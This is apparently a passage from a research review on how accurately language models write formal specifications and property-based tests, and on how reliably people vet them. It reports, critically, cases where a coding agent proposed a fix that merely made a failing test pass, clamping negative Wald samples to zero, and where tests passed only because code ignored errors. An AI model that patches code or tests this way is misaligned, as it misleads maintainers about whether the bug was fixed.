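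Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that have a single correct output for each input and for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification. The same model could solve 153 of them (82%) when it had to write an ordinary Python program, so the difficulty of the problems alone does not explain the errors. Unfamiliar notation may explain part of the gap. A deeper reason may be that a program only has to produce the right output, whereas a specification has to rule out every wrong one.

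Some of the faulty specifications accepted wrong answers. One accepted pairs of numbers with a common factor when the problem asked for pairs without one, and another accepted a rectangle that was not the best available. Other specifications omitted a guarantee about the problem's inputs. The verifier then has to prove that the program also works on inputs that never occur, so a correct program may fail verification. Gemini also wrote a complicated postcondition about overlapping intervals that rejected valid answers, although Claude Opus 4.6 had found a simpler, correct way to express the same requirement.

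Having GPT-5.3-Codex check its own specifications exposed only some of the errors. Of its 191 specifications that compiled but failed the tests, it classified 49 as correct. A different model might have detected more errors, but Agarwal and colleagues only had GPT-5.3-Codex check its own output.

### A requirement with possibly faulty code

People who want a specification often have both a written requirement and a program that may contain bugs. The model needs the program because a proof requires loop invariants about that program's own variables. But it should take the postcondition from the requirement, not from the program. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this.

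One of their problems defines a sequence of shapes on a grid. The first shape is a single cell, and each later shape adds every cell that shares a side with the previous one. The program has to return the number of cells in the nth shape. A correct program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1, which gives 1, 5 and 13 for the first three shapes. When GPT-5.5 was given only this program, it copied the formula into the postcondition, and the verifier accepted it immediately. When it was also given the requirement, it wrote a definition that builds each shape from the last, as the requirement does. That definition was right, but the verifier couldn't prove that the formula follows from it.

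So the copied specification scored better, although it contributed nothing. If the programmer had mistakenly written 2n(n + 1) + 1, which gives 13 cells for the second shape, a specification copied from the program would verify just as easily. The definition based on the text requires 5 cells, so it would expose the error.

Wang and colleagues collected 500 programming-contest problems and up to three contestants' C programs for each. The programs average 33 lines; 500 are correct and 903 are incorrect. The researchers asked three models for specifications in ACSL, a language for annotating C, and ran the verifier Frama-C. The models had to answer without extended reasoning, which may have lowered their scores.

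For the correct programs, Frama-C verified a smaller share of the specifications when the prompt included the requirement. Across the three models, it verified 22.7% of the specifications written from the code alone, 18.5% of those written from the code and the requirement, and 9.3% of those written from the requirement and the function's signature. Someone choosing a method by verification rate would therefore leave the requirement out of the prompt.

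The specification should make verification fail when the program is incorrect. The prompt contained the requirement and the program, but no hint that the program was wrong.

| Model | Correct programs verified | Incorrect programs verified | Share of valid specifications for incorrect programs that verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 of 500 (25.2%) | 33 of 903 (3.7%) | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78 of 500 (15.6%) | 69 of 903 (7.6%) | 13.5% |
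| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 of 500 (14.6%) | 83 of 903 (9.2%) | 16.9% |

In all, incorrect programs verified against 185 of the 1,730 specifications with valid syntax. Wang and colleagues classify 111 of these (60%) as following the faulty code and the rest as too weak to detect the fault. The total is more reliable than the split, because their classification rule depends partly on whether the specification fails when the program runs on test inputs. A program that provably satisfies a specification should never violate it, except on inputs that the precondition excludes. However, specifications that followed the code also outnumbered the weak ones for every model in the cases that Wang and colleagues labelled by hand.

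At face value, about 6% of the valid specifications reproduced the program's error, and the incorrect program verified against them. The real share of specifications that follow the code is probably higher, because Frama-C often fails to find a proof even when the program and its specification agree. For programs without branches or loops, where proofs are easiest, the incorrect program verified against 13% of the valid specifications from GPT-5.5, 31% from DeepSeek and 43% from GPT-5.4-mini.

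In the test runs, another 368 specifications failed to verify but accepted at least 60% of the program's wrong outputs. Verification must have failed for some other reason, such as a missing loop invariant. Together with the 185 that certified an incorrect program, these make up almost a third of the valid specifications.

Wang and colleagues count a specification as correct if verification fails and the specification rejects more than 40% of the wrong outputs. By this measure, each model wrote a correct specification for about a quarter of the incorrect programs. The measure is lenient in that it doesn't penalise a specification for also rejecting correct outputs. But it may also miss correct specifications, because GPT-5.5 often wrote ones too complex for the tests to classify, and none of these 303 count as correct.

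Suppose that half of the programs are faulty. The rates in the table then imply that a program that verifies against such a specification is correct 87% of the time with GPT-5.5, 67% with DeepSeek and 61% with GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 50% without verification. Even with GPT-5.5, three quarters of the correct programs would fail to verify.

Wang and colleagues compared their approach with HoarePrompt, in which the model describes in ordinary language what is true at each step of a program, then judges whether the program meets the requirement. On 557 of the programs, HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of the correct ones and 6.4% of the incorrect ones. If half the programs were faulty, 93% of the accepted programs would be correct. This informal method works better for deciding whether a single program is correct. But it produces only the model's judgment, whereas a person can read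 a specification, correct it and reuse it on the next version of the program.

Wang and colleagues tried having the model state the precondition and postcondition before looking at the code, but this barely changed the number of correct specifications for incorrect programs, which went from 676 to 680 across the three models. Adding up to three rounds of repair raised the number to 799, or 29.5% of all attempts. In this version, a language model decided when to stop, so a specification could be kept even if the program failed to satisfy it. GPT-5.5, however, did slightly worse with repair than without it.

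Repairing specifications is less reliable here because, as with ClassInvGen's filter, a failure may come from a bug in the program. A model that keeps revising a specification until it passes the verifier can remove the condition that exposed the bug. Reviewers would therefore benefit from seeing the failed versions as well as the one that passed.

### Why the scores are so far apart

The best scores in these studies range from about 25% to 78%, but they don't measure the same thing.

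| Study | Language or verifier | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Verus | The specification gives the right verdict on every test case | 77.8% |
| Bisharat and colleagues | TLA+ | The specification passes the model checker | 53.8% (14 of 26) |
| Fan and colleagues, English input | VeriFast | The function verifies | 36.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Rocq | A model can prove that the specification accepts every correct case, and can't prove that it accepts a wrong one | 28.0% |
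| Wang and colleagues, requirement and correct code | ACSL | The program verifies | 25.2% |

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report the Rocq result in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*. They gave six models the descriptions and reference solutions of 164 short programming problems and asked for specifications in Rocq, a system for writing machine-checked proofs. Like Agarwal and colleagues, they tested the specifications on known cases, with an average of 756 correct and 10 wrong cases per problem. But Rocq specifications don't generally run as code, so a language model had to prove that each specification accepts each correct case.

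Yang and colleagues also had experts write specifications for all 164 problems. The best prover they found, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, could prove all the correct cases for only 30.5% of the experts' specifications, and its own specifications scored 28.0%. The experts surely didn't get 70% of these simple problems wrong, which makes it more likely that the model's low score is due mainly to the difficulty of the proofs rather than to wrong specifications. However, 22% of the model's attempts failed to compile, so the similar scores don't establish that it writes specifications as well as the experts do.

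A stricter test can be even less informative. Yang and colleagues cite CLEVER, a benchmark that requires a model to prove that its specification is equivalent to an expert's, and also to write a program and prove it correct. The success rate was 0.6%, which is too low to show much about which models are better or whether they failed because of wrong specifications or failed proofs.

The specification language also matters. According to Bisharat and colleagues, only a few hundred TLA+ modules are public, compared with millions of examples of C, Python and Java, so models have seen little TLA+ in training. In Rocq, the share of specifications that compiled ranged from 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 78% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and Yang and colleagues consider syntax the first bottleneck. The studies also gave models different help with the notation. Models in the Verus study could read the documentation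 and correct their errors, while those in the TLA+ study received no error messages.

The Verus figures are the most relevant to people who vet specifications, because they come closest to measuring whether a specification agrees with its requirement. They suggest that the best models usually specify a well-described problem correctly but still make an error in at least one case in five. However, the figures come from contest problems, whose statements list the permitted inputs and define the correct output with unusual care. An ordinary request such as "remove duplicates" leaves more unspecified, so the error rate may well be higher.

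Outside software, too, a model might translate an expenses policy into rules that a computer can check, and the rules could be well formed, agree with every past decision and still misstate the policy. Measuring how often this happens requires expense claims that someone has reliably judged. People who turn to constraints because they don't know the right answers will usually have only a few such cases, perhaps the most clear-cut ones, and a wrong rule may well give the right verdict on those.

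## How good are the metamorphic relations and testable properties that models propose?

A metamorphic relation or a single property is easier for a model to propose than a complete specification, because it only has to hold for correct answers and fail for some wrong ones. It also doesn't require a verifier, since a computer can test it by running the program on many inputs.

*Property-based testing* automates this. The tester writes a general property and describes the inputs it applies to. A tool then generates hundreds of these inputs and looks for one that breaks the property. If it finds one, it simplifies that input as far as possible, so the tester sees a short failing case. For example, the tool could check the postcondition of a square-root function on many non-negative numbers. The best-known such tool for Python is Hypothesis.

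### From a prompt to a test

The prompt can be very short. Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise*, told GPT-4 what kind of system they wanted to test and what its main inputs and outputs were, and asked for eight relations. More recent prompts also suggest patterns to look for:

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Round trip | Decoding an encoded message returns the original message |
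| Idempotence | Sorting a list that is already sorted changes nothing |
| Symmetry | sin(π − x) = sin(x) |
| Monotonicity | A longer stay in a car park never costs less |
| Two implementations | A fast version and a simple version give the same result |

A pattern only suggests a property that a function might have, and most functions fit few patterns. For example, adding one to a number is not idempotent. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, therefore instruct their model to look for evidence of a property in the documentation, comments, or how other code uses the function. Their prompt includes the instruction, "Do not make up properties that you merely think are true."

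The model then writes a test and runs it. If the test fails, the model considers whether callers would realistically pass the failing input and whether the code is meant to have the property. If it decides that the failure is a false alarm, it usually narrows the range of inputs and tries again. If the test passes, the model checks that it tests something. In one run, a test passed only because the model had wrapped it in code that ignored errors. The model noticed this, removed the wrapper and found a bug.

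Even good patterns can lead to weak constraints. One example in the prompt is that a sorted list should have the same *set* of values as the original. A set ignores repetitions, which is also the mistake in Venter's specification. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates property-based testing with a faulty sorting program that turns [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2]. The output is in order and has the right set of values, so only the stricter property, that the output is a rearrangement of the input, exposes the fault.

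### Experts' marks for GPT-4's relations

Zhang and colleagues collected 72 relations for nine systems, from a sine function to a self-parking car. Experts in metamorphic testing marked them on seven criteria. Completeness, worth one point, required a starting input, a change to it and an expected effect on the output. The others were worth up to three points each: correctness, generalizability, novelty, clarity, computational feasibility, and how closely the relation concerned the system's main features. Zhang and colleagues also set up a version of GPT-4 to mark the relations by the same rules. It gave an average of 3.0 out of 3 for correctness on every system. The experts gave less:

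| System | Experts' average mark for correctness (out of 3) |
|---|---|
| Shortest path | 2.7 |
| Frequency analysis of a signal | 2.6 |
| Sine | 2.4 |
| Object detection for a self-driving car | 2.1 |
| Self-parking | 2.1 |
| Sum of a list | 2.0 |
| Linear regression | 1.9 |
| Weather forecasting | 1.6 |
| Traffic lights | 1.6 |

These marks do not measure how many relations were true. All the relations for the sum of a list were true. One, for example, was that appending a zero leaves the sum unchanged. They lost marks because the experts thought they merely restated what the program does. That matters little to somebody who wants to catch errors, because a program that broke one of these relations would still be wrong.

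The low marks for the more complex systems are more worrying. GPT-4 proposed that changing the size of a vehicle should "appropriately adjust" the parking strategy. The experts objected that this doesn't define an appropriate adjustment, and that a given system may not be designed to change its strategy at all. A computer can't check such a relation, so it can't yet be used as a constraint.

The highest-scoring system had a false relation. GPT-4 correctly proposed that *increasing* the length of a road outside the shortest path leaves that path the shortest, but it wrongly proposed the same for *decreasing* the length. Suppose the direct road from A to B is 5 km long and the detour through C is two 3 km roads. Shortening one of those to 1 km makes the detour 4 km long, so it becomes the shortest path.

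Under the marking rules, a relation that contradicts the system's specification should get zero for correctness. One zero among the eight relations would have limited the average to 21/8, or about 2.6. The experts' average was 2.7, so at least one of them must have given the false relation some marks. The error is easy to miss because the false relation reads almost exactly like the true one.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT could screen relations before people review them. This screen would have been useless for correctness, because GPT-4 gave every relation full marks. It also gave full marks for novelty to the relations for the sine function, which are textbook identities that the experts scored 1.0 for novelty. GPT-4 was also marking relations it had written itself. Current models are much better than GPT-4 at mathematics, so they may not repeat the mistake about shortest paths,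 but mathematical ability alone would not settle what counts as an appropriate way to park.

### 984 bug reports

Maaz and colleagues tested a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.1, on 100 Python packages. Fifteen came from Python's standard library, 15 were other well-known packages, and 70 were chosen at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. For each of the 933 modules in these packages, a coding agent looked for properties, tested them and wrote reports on any apparent bugs. It produced 984 reports, with at least one for 84% of the modules. The experiment cost $5,474, or $5.56 per report.

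The model then scored the reports, and Maaz and colleagues sampled 50 from the top-scoring 80%. Two of them judged each report independently and then discussed their disagreements. They concluded that 56% of the reports described valid bugs, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 70%, and that 32% described valid bugs worth reporting to the package's maintainers. The estimate of $9.93 per valid bug assumes that the 56% applies to all 984 reports. The sample left out the lowest-scoring fifth, so the real cost is probably higher. If none of those reports were valid, it would be about $12.

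The reviewers often disagreed at first. Their agreement was κ = 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In symbols, κ = (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is how often the reviewers agree and c is how often they would agree by chance. If each of them accepted about 56% of the reports, c is 0.56² + 0.44², or about 51%, and p is about 66%. So they probably disagreed on about a third of the reports, even though both had helped to build the tool. The 56% is therefore less certain than the confidence interval suggests, because the interval only reflects the size of the sample. (In a later article, the same researchers describe the 50 reports as "manually selected", not random. If so, the interval doesn't apply at all.)

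After this review, Maaz and colleagues wrote a new scoring guide, and the model used it to rank all the reports. Of the 21 with full marks, 18 were valid and 17 were also worth reporting. Unlike in Zhang and colleagues' study, a model's marks helped people decide what to read. But if 56% of the top 80% of reports were valid, there were about 440 valid ones, so someone who read only the 21 with full marks would have missed about 96% of them.

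In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues ran a second round on ten important packages with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They paid three experts to review the most serious reports, which took an average of one hour per bug. They dropped any report that one of the experts was unsure about, then checked the rest themselves. At that rate, a person would need about 25 working weeks to review all 984 reports from the first round, which the agent wrote in 137 hours. The experts were looking for bugs worth a maintainer's time, which is a higher standard than whether a property is true. Still, the experiment suggests that reviewing reports can easily take longer than generating them.

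### The Wald distribution and the date of Easter

A good property and a bad one can look very similar, as two of the reports show. The first concerns a function in NumPy, Python's main library for numerical work, that draws random numbers from the *Wald distribution*. This distribution by definition produces only positive numbers, so the agent tested that no sample was negative. The test failed when the distribution's mean was very large, about 100 million, because the function subtracted two nearly equal numbers, which magnified the rounding errors. NumPy's maintainers confirmed the bug and accepted a fix from Maaz and colleagues.

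The property is sound, but it covers little of what the function should do. The agent's suggested fix was to replace every negative sample with zero, which would have satisfied the test but left the calculation as inaccurate as before. The researchers instead replaced the formula, and the maintainers found that this reduced the relative error by almost ten orders of magnitude.

The second report concerns a function in the package python-dateutil that calculates the date of Easter by one of three methods. The agent's property was that Easter always falls on a Sunday in March or April. For the year 2480, the Julian method returned 19 April, which is a Friday in Python's calendar, and the Orthodox method returned Sunday, 5 May, which is outside March and April. The agent reported both results as errors.

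In 2480, 19 April in the Julian calendar and 5 May in the Gregorian calendar will be the same day, because the Julian calendar will be 16 days behind. The maintainers replied that the function was behaving as intended, although they admitted its meaning was confusing. The condition on the month is also wrong for the Orthodox method, since Orthodox Easter fell on 5 May in 2024.

The property "Wald samples are never negative" can be checked against the mathematical definition of the Wald distribution, which NumPy's documentation names. "Easter is on a Sunday" depends on which calendar the programmers had in mind when they wrote the function, even though it sounds at least as safe. Maaz and colleagues conclude that when code rests on an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can decide which property is correct. They mention a similar false alarm about LookupDict, a type in the requests package.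 The agent expected it to behave like an ordinary Python dictionary because of its name and its place in the code, but a maintainer had already said in 2022 that it shouldn't.

Another defect in the test printed in the Easter report is that it ignores every error, including a failure of the property itself, so it would pass whatever dates the function returned. The failing dates come from a separate script. A reviewer who read only an English summary of the property would miss this defect.

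### A valid bug report does not prove that the property is valid

A false property can also expose a real bug. One of the packages, a tool for Amazon's cloud services, has a function that computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint of its input. The agent's property was that two different lists always have different hashes. This is false, because there are more possible lists than fingerprints of a fixed length. The function was also meant to sort each list before hashing it, so [1, 2] and [2, 1] should have the same hash. But a mistake in the sorting step gave *every* list the same hash, which was certainly a bug. The bug report was right, but anyone reviewing the property as a permanent constraint should reject or correct it.

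The 56% figure also leaves out most of the properties the agent proposed. The agent didn't report properties that passed their tests, whether useful or vacuous, or failures it judged to be false alarms. The share of sound properties among all those it proposed could therefore be higher or lower than 56%.

A study by Vikram and colleagues (2023), cited by Maaz and colleagues, comes closer to measuring the properties themselves. It had language models write property-based tests from the documentation of 40 Python functions. With the best model and prompt, 41% of the tests ran without errors and passed on the existing code, and the tests covered at most 21% of the documented properties. Those models are long out of date, but the coverage figure measures how many documented properties the model left out, which bug reports can't measure.

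### PBT-Bench

Jing and colleagues measured how well models find bugs by inserting 365 bugs into 40 Python libraries and grouping them into 100 problems. Each agent received a faulty library, its documentation and a set of tests that didn't detect the bugs. A bug counted as found if one of the agent's tests failed on the faulty version and passed once that bug was removed. A test of a false property would usually not count as finding a bug, because it would fail on both versions.

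The researchers tried two prompts. In the open-ended one, they asked for tests that exposed a problem. In the other, they asked for property-based tests, suggested patterns such as round trips, and told the agent to derive the properties from the documentation before reading any code.

| Model | Bugs found, property-testing prompt | Bugs found, open-ended prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.4% | 76.7% |
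| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 78.0% | 53.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.1% | 66.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.8% | 56.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.0% | 64.2% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 58.1% | 37.8% |
| Qwen 3.5-30B-A3B | 54.3% | 31.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 42.1% | 50.1% |

The property-testing prompt clearly helped Sonnet, the two Qwen models and Step. Sonnet found every bug in 67% of the problems with this prompt, compared with 43% with the open-ended one. For the other four models, the differences are too small relative to random variation to tell whether the prompt helped or hurt. The newest model tested dates from February 2026, so the best current models may well score higher. Jing and colleagues also discarded problems on which both Sonnet and GLM had found every bug in a trial run, which makes the benchmark harder for those two models.

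Bugs that involved several operations were the hardest to find. With the property-testing prompt, Sonnet found 93% of the bugs that depended on a single condition on the input, but 75% of those that appeared only after a particular sequence of operations or when comparing several runs. Different models and prompts missed different bugs. If a bug counts as found when the same model and prompt caught it in at least two of three attempts, Sonnet with the property-testing prompt found 317 of the 365 bugs (87%). Adding its results from the open-ended prompt raised this to 95%, and all the models and prompts together found all but two.

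In a sample of failed attempts, 59% of those made with the open-ended prompt contained an incorrect expectation, so the test failed on the corrected library as well. With the property-testing prompt, this fell to 21%, and the most common problems were in the choice of inputs. In 31% of these failures, the agent had told Hypothesis to skip the inputs that would have triggered the bug, and in another 31% it had chosen a range in which those inputs almost never occurred.

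One bug appeared only when two values were equal, but Sonnet's test made Hypothesis discard those cases. The agent in Maaz and colleagues' study is instructed to narrow the inputs after a false alarm and to prefer testing too few kinds of input to testing too many. This spares reviewers some bad reports, but it could also cause the agent to miss bugs in the same way. Reviewers should therefore read the description of a property's inputs as carefully as the property itself.

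A round-trip test can pass despite a bug if the reading code repeats the error in the writing code, because the result still matches the original. In one failed attempt, Grok checked a calendar program by writing out a calendar and reading it back with the same faulty library.

The scores in the table don't penalise an agent for writing false properties alongside good ones. GLM wrote 96 tests for one problem, and if any of them exposes a bug, the bug counts as found, even if a reviewer would have to reject many of the others. So PBT-Bench shows that models can usually propose at least one sound property that catches a given bug, but it doesn't measure how many bad candidates a person would have to read to find that property. The choice of bugs also favours the models, because Jing and colleagues included only bugs that violate the documentation and that property-based testing can detect.

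### Relations for systems that work with language

Metamorphic relations are less exact when the inputs and outputs are ordinary language. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collected 191 relations from 44 papers and used 36 of them to test three language models, including GPT-4. Researchers had proposed these relations, so the study shows how well existing relations work but doesn't measure how good models are at inventing them.

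A typical metamorphic relation is that paraphrasing a question shouldn't change the answer. Cho and colleagues applied the relations to four tasks: answering questions about a text, judging whether one statement follows from another, rating the sentiment of a sentence, and naming the relationship between two people or things. They used ordinary code for simple changes to the input, such as adding spelling mistakes, and a language model for harder ones, such as paraphrasing. In about 561,000 tests, the answers violated the relation being tested 18% of the time on average.

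Cho and colleagues inspected 967 of these violations and judged 62% to be real faults. They had sampled equally from each combination of model, task and relation, so the share among all violations could differ. They considered the relation itself nonsensical for the input in only one of the 967 cases. Most of the other false alarms came from errors in applying the relation. For example, one change was supposed to add a harmless spelling mistake to "What is the capital of Chile?" but turned "capital" into "apitpul". In other cases, the software that compared the answers made an error, such as treating "son" and "successor" as conflicting when both describe how Charles II was related to Charles I.

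Rerunning a test is a poor way to separate real faults from false alarms, because a false alarm caused by a bad paraphrase can recur every time. Among the inspected violations, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms recurred in all ten runs.

The inputs came from datasets with known answers, so Cho and colleagues could also see what the relations missed. They compared each relation's verdict with the *label*, the known correct answer to the original question:

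| | Original answer agrees with the label | Original answer disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The labels flagged about 37% of the cases and the relations about 21%. Some of the 11% in the lower left are faults that the labels could not reveal, because the labels cover only the original question and the model may have answered the altered one incorrectly. But the relation still held in nearly three quarters of the cases where the original answer was wrong according to the label.

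Part of this comes from the task of naming relationships, where several answers can be right but the dataset accepts only one. Judging whether one statement follows from another is a fairer test because it has only three possible answers, which a computer can compare exactly. On that task, too, the relations held in about four fifths of the cases where the original answer was wrong. Sentiment rating was the exception, as the relations flagged more cases than the labels did.

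The models in this study are old, and newer ones presumably make fewer mistakes. But a system that makes the same mistake on both questions will satisfy the relation however capable it is. For example, a route planner whose map lacks a bridge will give the same unnecessarily long route in both directions.

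## Can people tell a correct constraint from an incorrect one?

Tests and proofs can remove some incorrect candidates, but a person has to judge the rest. Vetting works only if that person can usually tell correct constraints from incorrect ones. Few researchers have measured how often reviewers get this right, and most of them tested students or volunteers, who accepted many incorrect constraints and rejected many correct ones.

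### How mistakes affect the approved set

Suppose a proposer produces 100 candidates, and 80 of them are correct. A reviewer rejects 20% of the correct candidates and accepts 40% of the incorrect ones. The approved set then contains 64 correct constraints and 8 incorrect ones, so 11% of it is wrong, compared with 20% of the original candidates.

In general, let w be the share of candidates that are incorrect, a the share of incorrect candidates that the reviewer accepts, and r the share of correct candidates that the reviewer rejects. The incorrect share of the approved set is then aw / (aw + (1 − r)(1 − w)). The same reviewer would get very different results with a better or worse proposer:

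| Correct candidates out of 100 | Correct ones approved | Incorrect ones approved | Incorrect share of the approved set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| 80 | 64 | 8 | 11% |
| 95 | 76 | 2 | 3% |

With the best of these proposers, the reviewer discards 19 correct constraints to remove 3 incorrect ones. If a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm, it might be better to accept all 100 candidates unread. But the calculation assumes that the reviewer's error rates stay the same, and someone who rarely sees an incorrect candidate may become less careful.

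### Thirty students and three Java classes

The most direct measurements of these error rates come from Staats, Hong and colleagues in *Understanding User Understanding* (2012). They used Daikon, which infers invariants from recorded runs, on three Java classes: a stack, a matrix and a polynomial function. They gave Daikon 1,000 random tests per class so that most of its invariants would be correct but incorrect ones would still be common. Between 17% and 35% of the invariants were incorrect, depending on the class.

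The participants were 11 graduate students at KAIST, a South Korean university, and 19 undergraduates at Kyungpook National University. Each received the code of one class on paper. They first spent 20 to 25 minutes studying it and writing five invariants of their own. Then they marked each of Daikon's 84 to 127 invariants as correct or incorrect, or left it unmarked if they were unsure or ran out of time. They had less than 45 seconds for each invariant.

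To determine which invariants were correct, Staats and colleagues tried to break each one with 100,000 random tests and with a second test generator, which they wrote by hand for each class and ran for 24 hours. Three of the researchers then looked for counterexamples to the remaining invariants. They counted an invariant as correct if all these attempts failed, so the only possible mistakes are false invariants counted as correct, and there may be a few of these.

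| Students and class | Correct invariants rejected | Incorrect invariants accepted | Incorrect share before vetting | Incorrect share after vetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates, stack | 9.1% | 44.5% | 35% | 21% |
| Graduates, matrix | 24.1% | 26.1% | 18% | 7% |
| Graduates, polynomial | 28.6% | 53.9% | 21% | 17% |
| Undergraduates, stack | 25.5% | 58.6% | 35% | 30% |
| Undergraduates, matrix | 31.0% | 39.9% | 20% | 13% |
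| Undergraduates, polynomial | 31.7% | 45.3% | 17% | 12% |

The error rates are averages over the students in each group and leave out unmarked invariants. (The paper's introduction gives 39.8% as the highest error rate for correct invariants, but the detailed results show 31.7%.) The last column applies the formula from the 100-candidate example to these averages.

Vetting helped in every group, but sometimes very little. The undergraduates who judged the stack accepted 74.5% of the correct invariants and 58.6% of the incorrect ones. Keeping only the invariants they accepted would have discarded a quarter of the correct ones and reduced the incorrect share from 35% to 30%. The graduates who judged the matrix cut the incorrect share by more than half.

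Individual students also differed widely. Among the undergraduates who judged the polynomial class, the least successful recognised 7% of the incorrect invariants and the most successful 86%. Staats and colleagues looked for an explanation in the students' grades and programming experience, and in the invariants' length and operators, but found no correlation above 0.3. Only three to seven students judged each class in each study, so a moderate effect of grades or experience could easily have gone unnoticed.

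Students rejected correct invariants more often than the researchers expected. The researchers had thought this would be rare because it means believing in a counterexample that doesn't exist. They were also surprised that many invariants divided the students, as they had expected most to be either easy for everyone or hard for everyone. No group had more than six invariants that all its members misjudged, so a second reviewer might catch many of the first one's mistakes. However, the students who judged the difficult invariants correctly were mostly those who did well overall, so two weak reviewers may well miss the same ones.

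Staats and colleagues examined the incorrect invariants that more than 80% of students had misjudged. One pattern they found involved a stack's "top" operation, which returns the item at the top of the stack, or null if the stack is empty. Daikon inferred that the result is null exactly when the stack is empty. This is false, because a user of the class can put null itself on the stack, and "top" then returns null even though the stack isn't empty. But the invariant sounds like a description of what the code does. Another pattern involved a helper function that treats two missing lists as unequal, so an invariant that looked trivially true could fail.

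In practice, a reviewer might reasonably accept the invariant about the empty stack. Perhaps nobody should put null on the stack, and a check that flags it would be useful. The students couldn't accept it on those grounds, because the researchers had told them to treat the program as correct and to judge only whether each invariant matched its current behaviour. Staats and colleagues also removed all of Daikon's preconditions, since a tester cannot know which inputs the programmer intended to allow. The printed code therefore contained everything the students needed. Reviewers who vet constraints on an AI system's answers must also decide what the right behaviour is, which this experiment deliberately left out.

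### The same stack with a checker

An earlier study, which used the same stack class for part of its experiment, gave a much more favourable picture. Nimmer's master's thesis, *Automatic Generation and Checking of Program Specifications* (2002), describes an experiment on how people used Daikon's output. The 41 participants were experienced programmers, most of them graduate students. They had up to an hour for each of two small classes to annotate the code until ESC/Java, the checker that Houdini also uses, could rule out run-time errors.

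Some participants started with almost no annotations, some had help from a version of Houdini, and others started with Daikon's suggestions already in the code. Nimmer deliberately generated some of these suggestions from very poor tests. In the worst sets, only 54% of the suggestions for the stack and 37% of those for a queue were correct.

The poor suggestions did little harm. On average, 98% of the annotations in participants' final answers were correct for the stack and a third class, which stored disjoint sets, and 88% were correct for the queue, which nobody completed. Participants who started with Daikon's suggestions were not significantly less accurate than the others. Excluding the queue, 71% of attempts with Daikon or Houdini succeeded, compared with 36% of attempts without either tool. In interviews, most participants who had used Daikon said its incorrect suggestions were easy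 to remove, although some complicated ones took a while. Nimmer concluded that users "effortlessly discard poor suggestions".

The main difference from the later study is that ESC/Java warned participants about every annotation it couldn't prove. They could then delete or change the annotation and run the checker again, so they didn't need to think of the case where somebody pushes null onto a stack. Staats and colleagues provided no checker because they couldn't assume that testers would have one. They had wanted to use such a tool themselves to establish the right answers, but none of the roughly ten they tried worked on their code and invariants.

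Nimmer's participants did have trouble with one false suggestion for the disjoint-sets class. In this class, every element has a number and can have a "parent", which is another element of the same set. The suggestion was that a parent's number is always lower than its child's. This happened to be true in the poor tests and in the textbook diagrams that Nimmer had given the participants. Some of them believed it was a rule and spent time trying to make ESC/Java prove it. Without the checker, they might well have approved it.

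A checker makes it easier to tell whether a constraint is true of a program. It doesn't flag a constraint that the program satisfies but the user doesn't want, as with the bank's faulty withdrawal procedure.

### Judging what a specification allows

In the experiment with Java classes, the students judged whether an invariant was always true. Reviewers also need to judge whether a specification is strong enough to exclude bad outcomes. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL* using *signal temporal logic*, a notation for stating what must hold throughout a period or at some moment within it. Engineers use it to control how robots move.

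The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to take a flag and bring it home without being caught by red players, who stood still. Participants saw a starting position and a specification for blue's movements. They had to choose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
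- It is invalid, because some plan that satisfies it loses.

Suppose a specification requires blue to bring the flag home by step 30 and to keep away from red for the first 20 steps. Many plans that satisfy it will win, but it also allows a plan in which blue runs into a red player at step 25 on the way home, so it is invalid. In the terms used for sorting, it is incomplete. A valid specification in this experiment may still be unsound, because it can forbid some winning plans as long as every plan it allows wins.

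Siu and colleagues recruited 62 participants, mostly members of the public but also researchers who work with formal specifications. Each participant judged 30 specifications chosen at random from 60 and earned more for each correct answer. On average they got 45% right, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among three answers. But half of the 60 specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

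Participants were usually right about valid specifications but wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards approving. They suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, although a single winning plan doesn't show that every allowed plan wins. The same pattern could also arise without this bias, because losing plans are hard to find and people approve a specification when they can't find one.

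The students who judged Java invariants also did better on correct candidates than on incorrect ones. However, they rejected many correct invariants, so they were not simply approving everything.

Siu and colleagues presented the specifications as formulas, as indented English text or as decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but their accuracy didn't differ significantly between formats, which suggests that unfamiliar symbols weren't the main problem. Longer and more deeply nested specifications weren't significantly harder either, though all were short (17 to 49 symbols).

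People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but the correlation between familiarity and score was only 0.28. The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. Among the rest, confidence was slightly higher for correct answers, but the difference was too small to be useful. A supervisor therefore couldn't find the mistakes by rechecking only the answers that reviewers felt unsure about.

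Siu and colleagues searched papers from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that claimed temporal logic is easy for people to interpret. None of the papers had tested this claim on anyone but their own authors.

### Asking reviewers for examples

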